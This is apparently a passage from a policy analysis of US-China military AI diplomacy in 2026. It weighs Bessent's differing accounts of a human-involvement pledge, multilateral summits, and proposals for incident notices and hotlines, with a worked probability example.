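The main news on military AI came from a television interview. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him but no joint text. Within the interview he described the agreement in three ways:

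- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These versions would have very different effects. Suppose an officer launches 1,000 armed drones, and each then chooses its own target. The third version allows this because a human launched the operation. The first could forbid it because no human took part in choosing the targets. Directive 3000.09 permits such drones, so the first version could require the United States to change its rules. The third would probably change nothing, because no country is known to let a machine start a major operation.

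"Involved" is vague too. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, warns in his reply to Sisson that in many systems nominally under human control, the person only gives formal approval. An operator who has to approve 1,000 targets in an hour has 3.6 seconds for each.

China's public emphasis was broader. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) says Xi also called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. These accounts are compatible with Bessent's, but without a text, an officer in either country has nothing to check a weapon against, and a later government could choose whichever version suited it.

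### Multilateral meetings

Other countries have tried to agree on military AI in larger groups. The main series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action".

The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration, a list of 20 principles that included human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. The United States and China declined to sign. Their refusal suggests that they saw a disadvantage in accepting even a list that was drawn up with others and not legally binding. It does not prove that either rejects human responsibility, because the principles overlapped heavily with what both governments already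 say in public.

Their stated positions on international rules differ. Qi writes that China wants widely accepted rules for military AI under the United Nations, but China did not sign in Spain. EconoTimes reported that at Shenzhen Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI. He still made an agreement with Xi. For now, a bilateral understanding seems easier for both than a multilateral one, though it leaves out Russia and every other country with armed drones.

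### Where talks could begin

Rivals could keep military AI out of their talks, at least at first. Sun comes close to proposing this in the essays by Xiao and colleagues. He would build on the 2024 nuclear principle by bringing in other nuclear powers, but he advises against "rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". He sees more room for talks on civilian risks. Xiao would begin with misuse by terrorists and criminals, which neither government wants, and considers child protection and employment even less sensitive.

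This approach suits the secrecy that surrounds weapons, and it matches what Bessent said the talks were for in May. But the boundary is hard to draw. The American military used Claude, a general-purpose model, to help organise attacks in Iran, so talks about testing such models before release would concern a military tool even if nobody mentioned the military. Leaving weapons out of the talks would also exclude the accidents most likely to be mistaken for attacks.

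Others want to begin with military AI. Before the Geneva talks, Brookings argued that governments could usefully discuss military uses, including how to avoid unintended escalation. Qi would make military AI a core subject of security talks, on a par with nuclear weapons. The 2024 nuclear statement shows that the two countries can agree on a military principle, and Bessent's account of Shenzhen may be another example. But both principles require little beyond what each side was already doing, so they are poor evidence that the governments would accept limits that required them to give something up, such as a ban on drones that choose their own targets.

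Kahl proposes a narrower military commitment. Each side would promise that a human must authorise any use of weapons during peacetime encounters, such as when one country's fighter intercepts another's aircraft. Neither side could easily verify compliance, but the promise would be clear and a pilot could be told to follow it.

The remaining option is to begin with shared definitions and incident notices, including military ones. Kahl wants a common list of failure types, agreed definitions of dangerous actions, and standard procedures for when a military AI system does something unintended. Sun suggests keeping logs of errors, such as a drone misidentifying a target. Xiao would start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supports incident reporting and early warning, provided the United States does not write the rules alone, according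 to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Qi would use an incident channel only to establish whether a dangerous event is real, local or spreading, not to settle blame. His proposed message would give the time, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about who or what caused the event, any signs of faked signals, and the steps taken to contain it. For a stray drone, that could be a few sentences. The message would not have to include the drone's code, its range or the reason its filter failed, so it does fairly well on the tests for sharing.

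The best precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Dong Ting, another contributor to the essays by Xiao and colleagues, writes that one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode. The two governments set up the hotline in 1963 and used it during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973. Dong credits it with giving leaders a few more hours to think, though it settled none of their underlying disputes.

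A notice helps only if the receiver has reason to believe it. Suppose a country detects a foreign drone over its territory and thinks there is a 20% chance it is an attack. From experience, it expects its rival to send an accident notice after 90% of real accidents and a false one during 30% of attacks. If a notice arrives, the country's estimate of the chance of an attack falls to about 8%. If it expected a false notice during 90% of attacks too, the notice would carry no information, and the estimate would stay at 20%.

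Once a channel exists, silence is also evidence. With the first set of figures, the chance of an attack rises to 64% if no notice arrives. An unreported accident could look more threatening than it would have without a channel, even if it went unreported perhaps only because no officer was on duty or the drone's owner was embarrassed. The two governments would need to staff the line at all hours and practise using it, preferably on minor incidents, before they relied on it in a crisis.

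Definitions and notices have the strongest case of the three options, mainly because they reveal little and would do limited damage if one side cheated. They would also help with the other two, since civilian talks need a common meaning for "incident" and a promise about human control needs one for "control". The evidence is still thin, because the glossaries have no official force and the hotline connected leaders who were worried about weapons they understood well. Better definitions also would not reveal how many autonomous weapons either country has.

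The choice may depend on what the September channel covers. If it covers only the large models made by AI companies, it won't cover a military drone that crosses a border because of a software fault. Including the drone would require the armed forces to take part, and the public announcements don't mention them.
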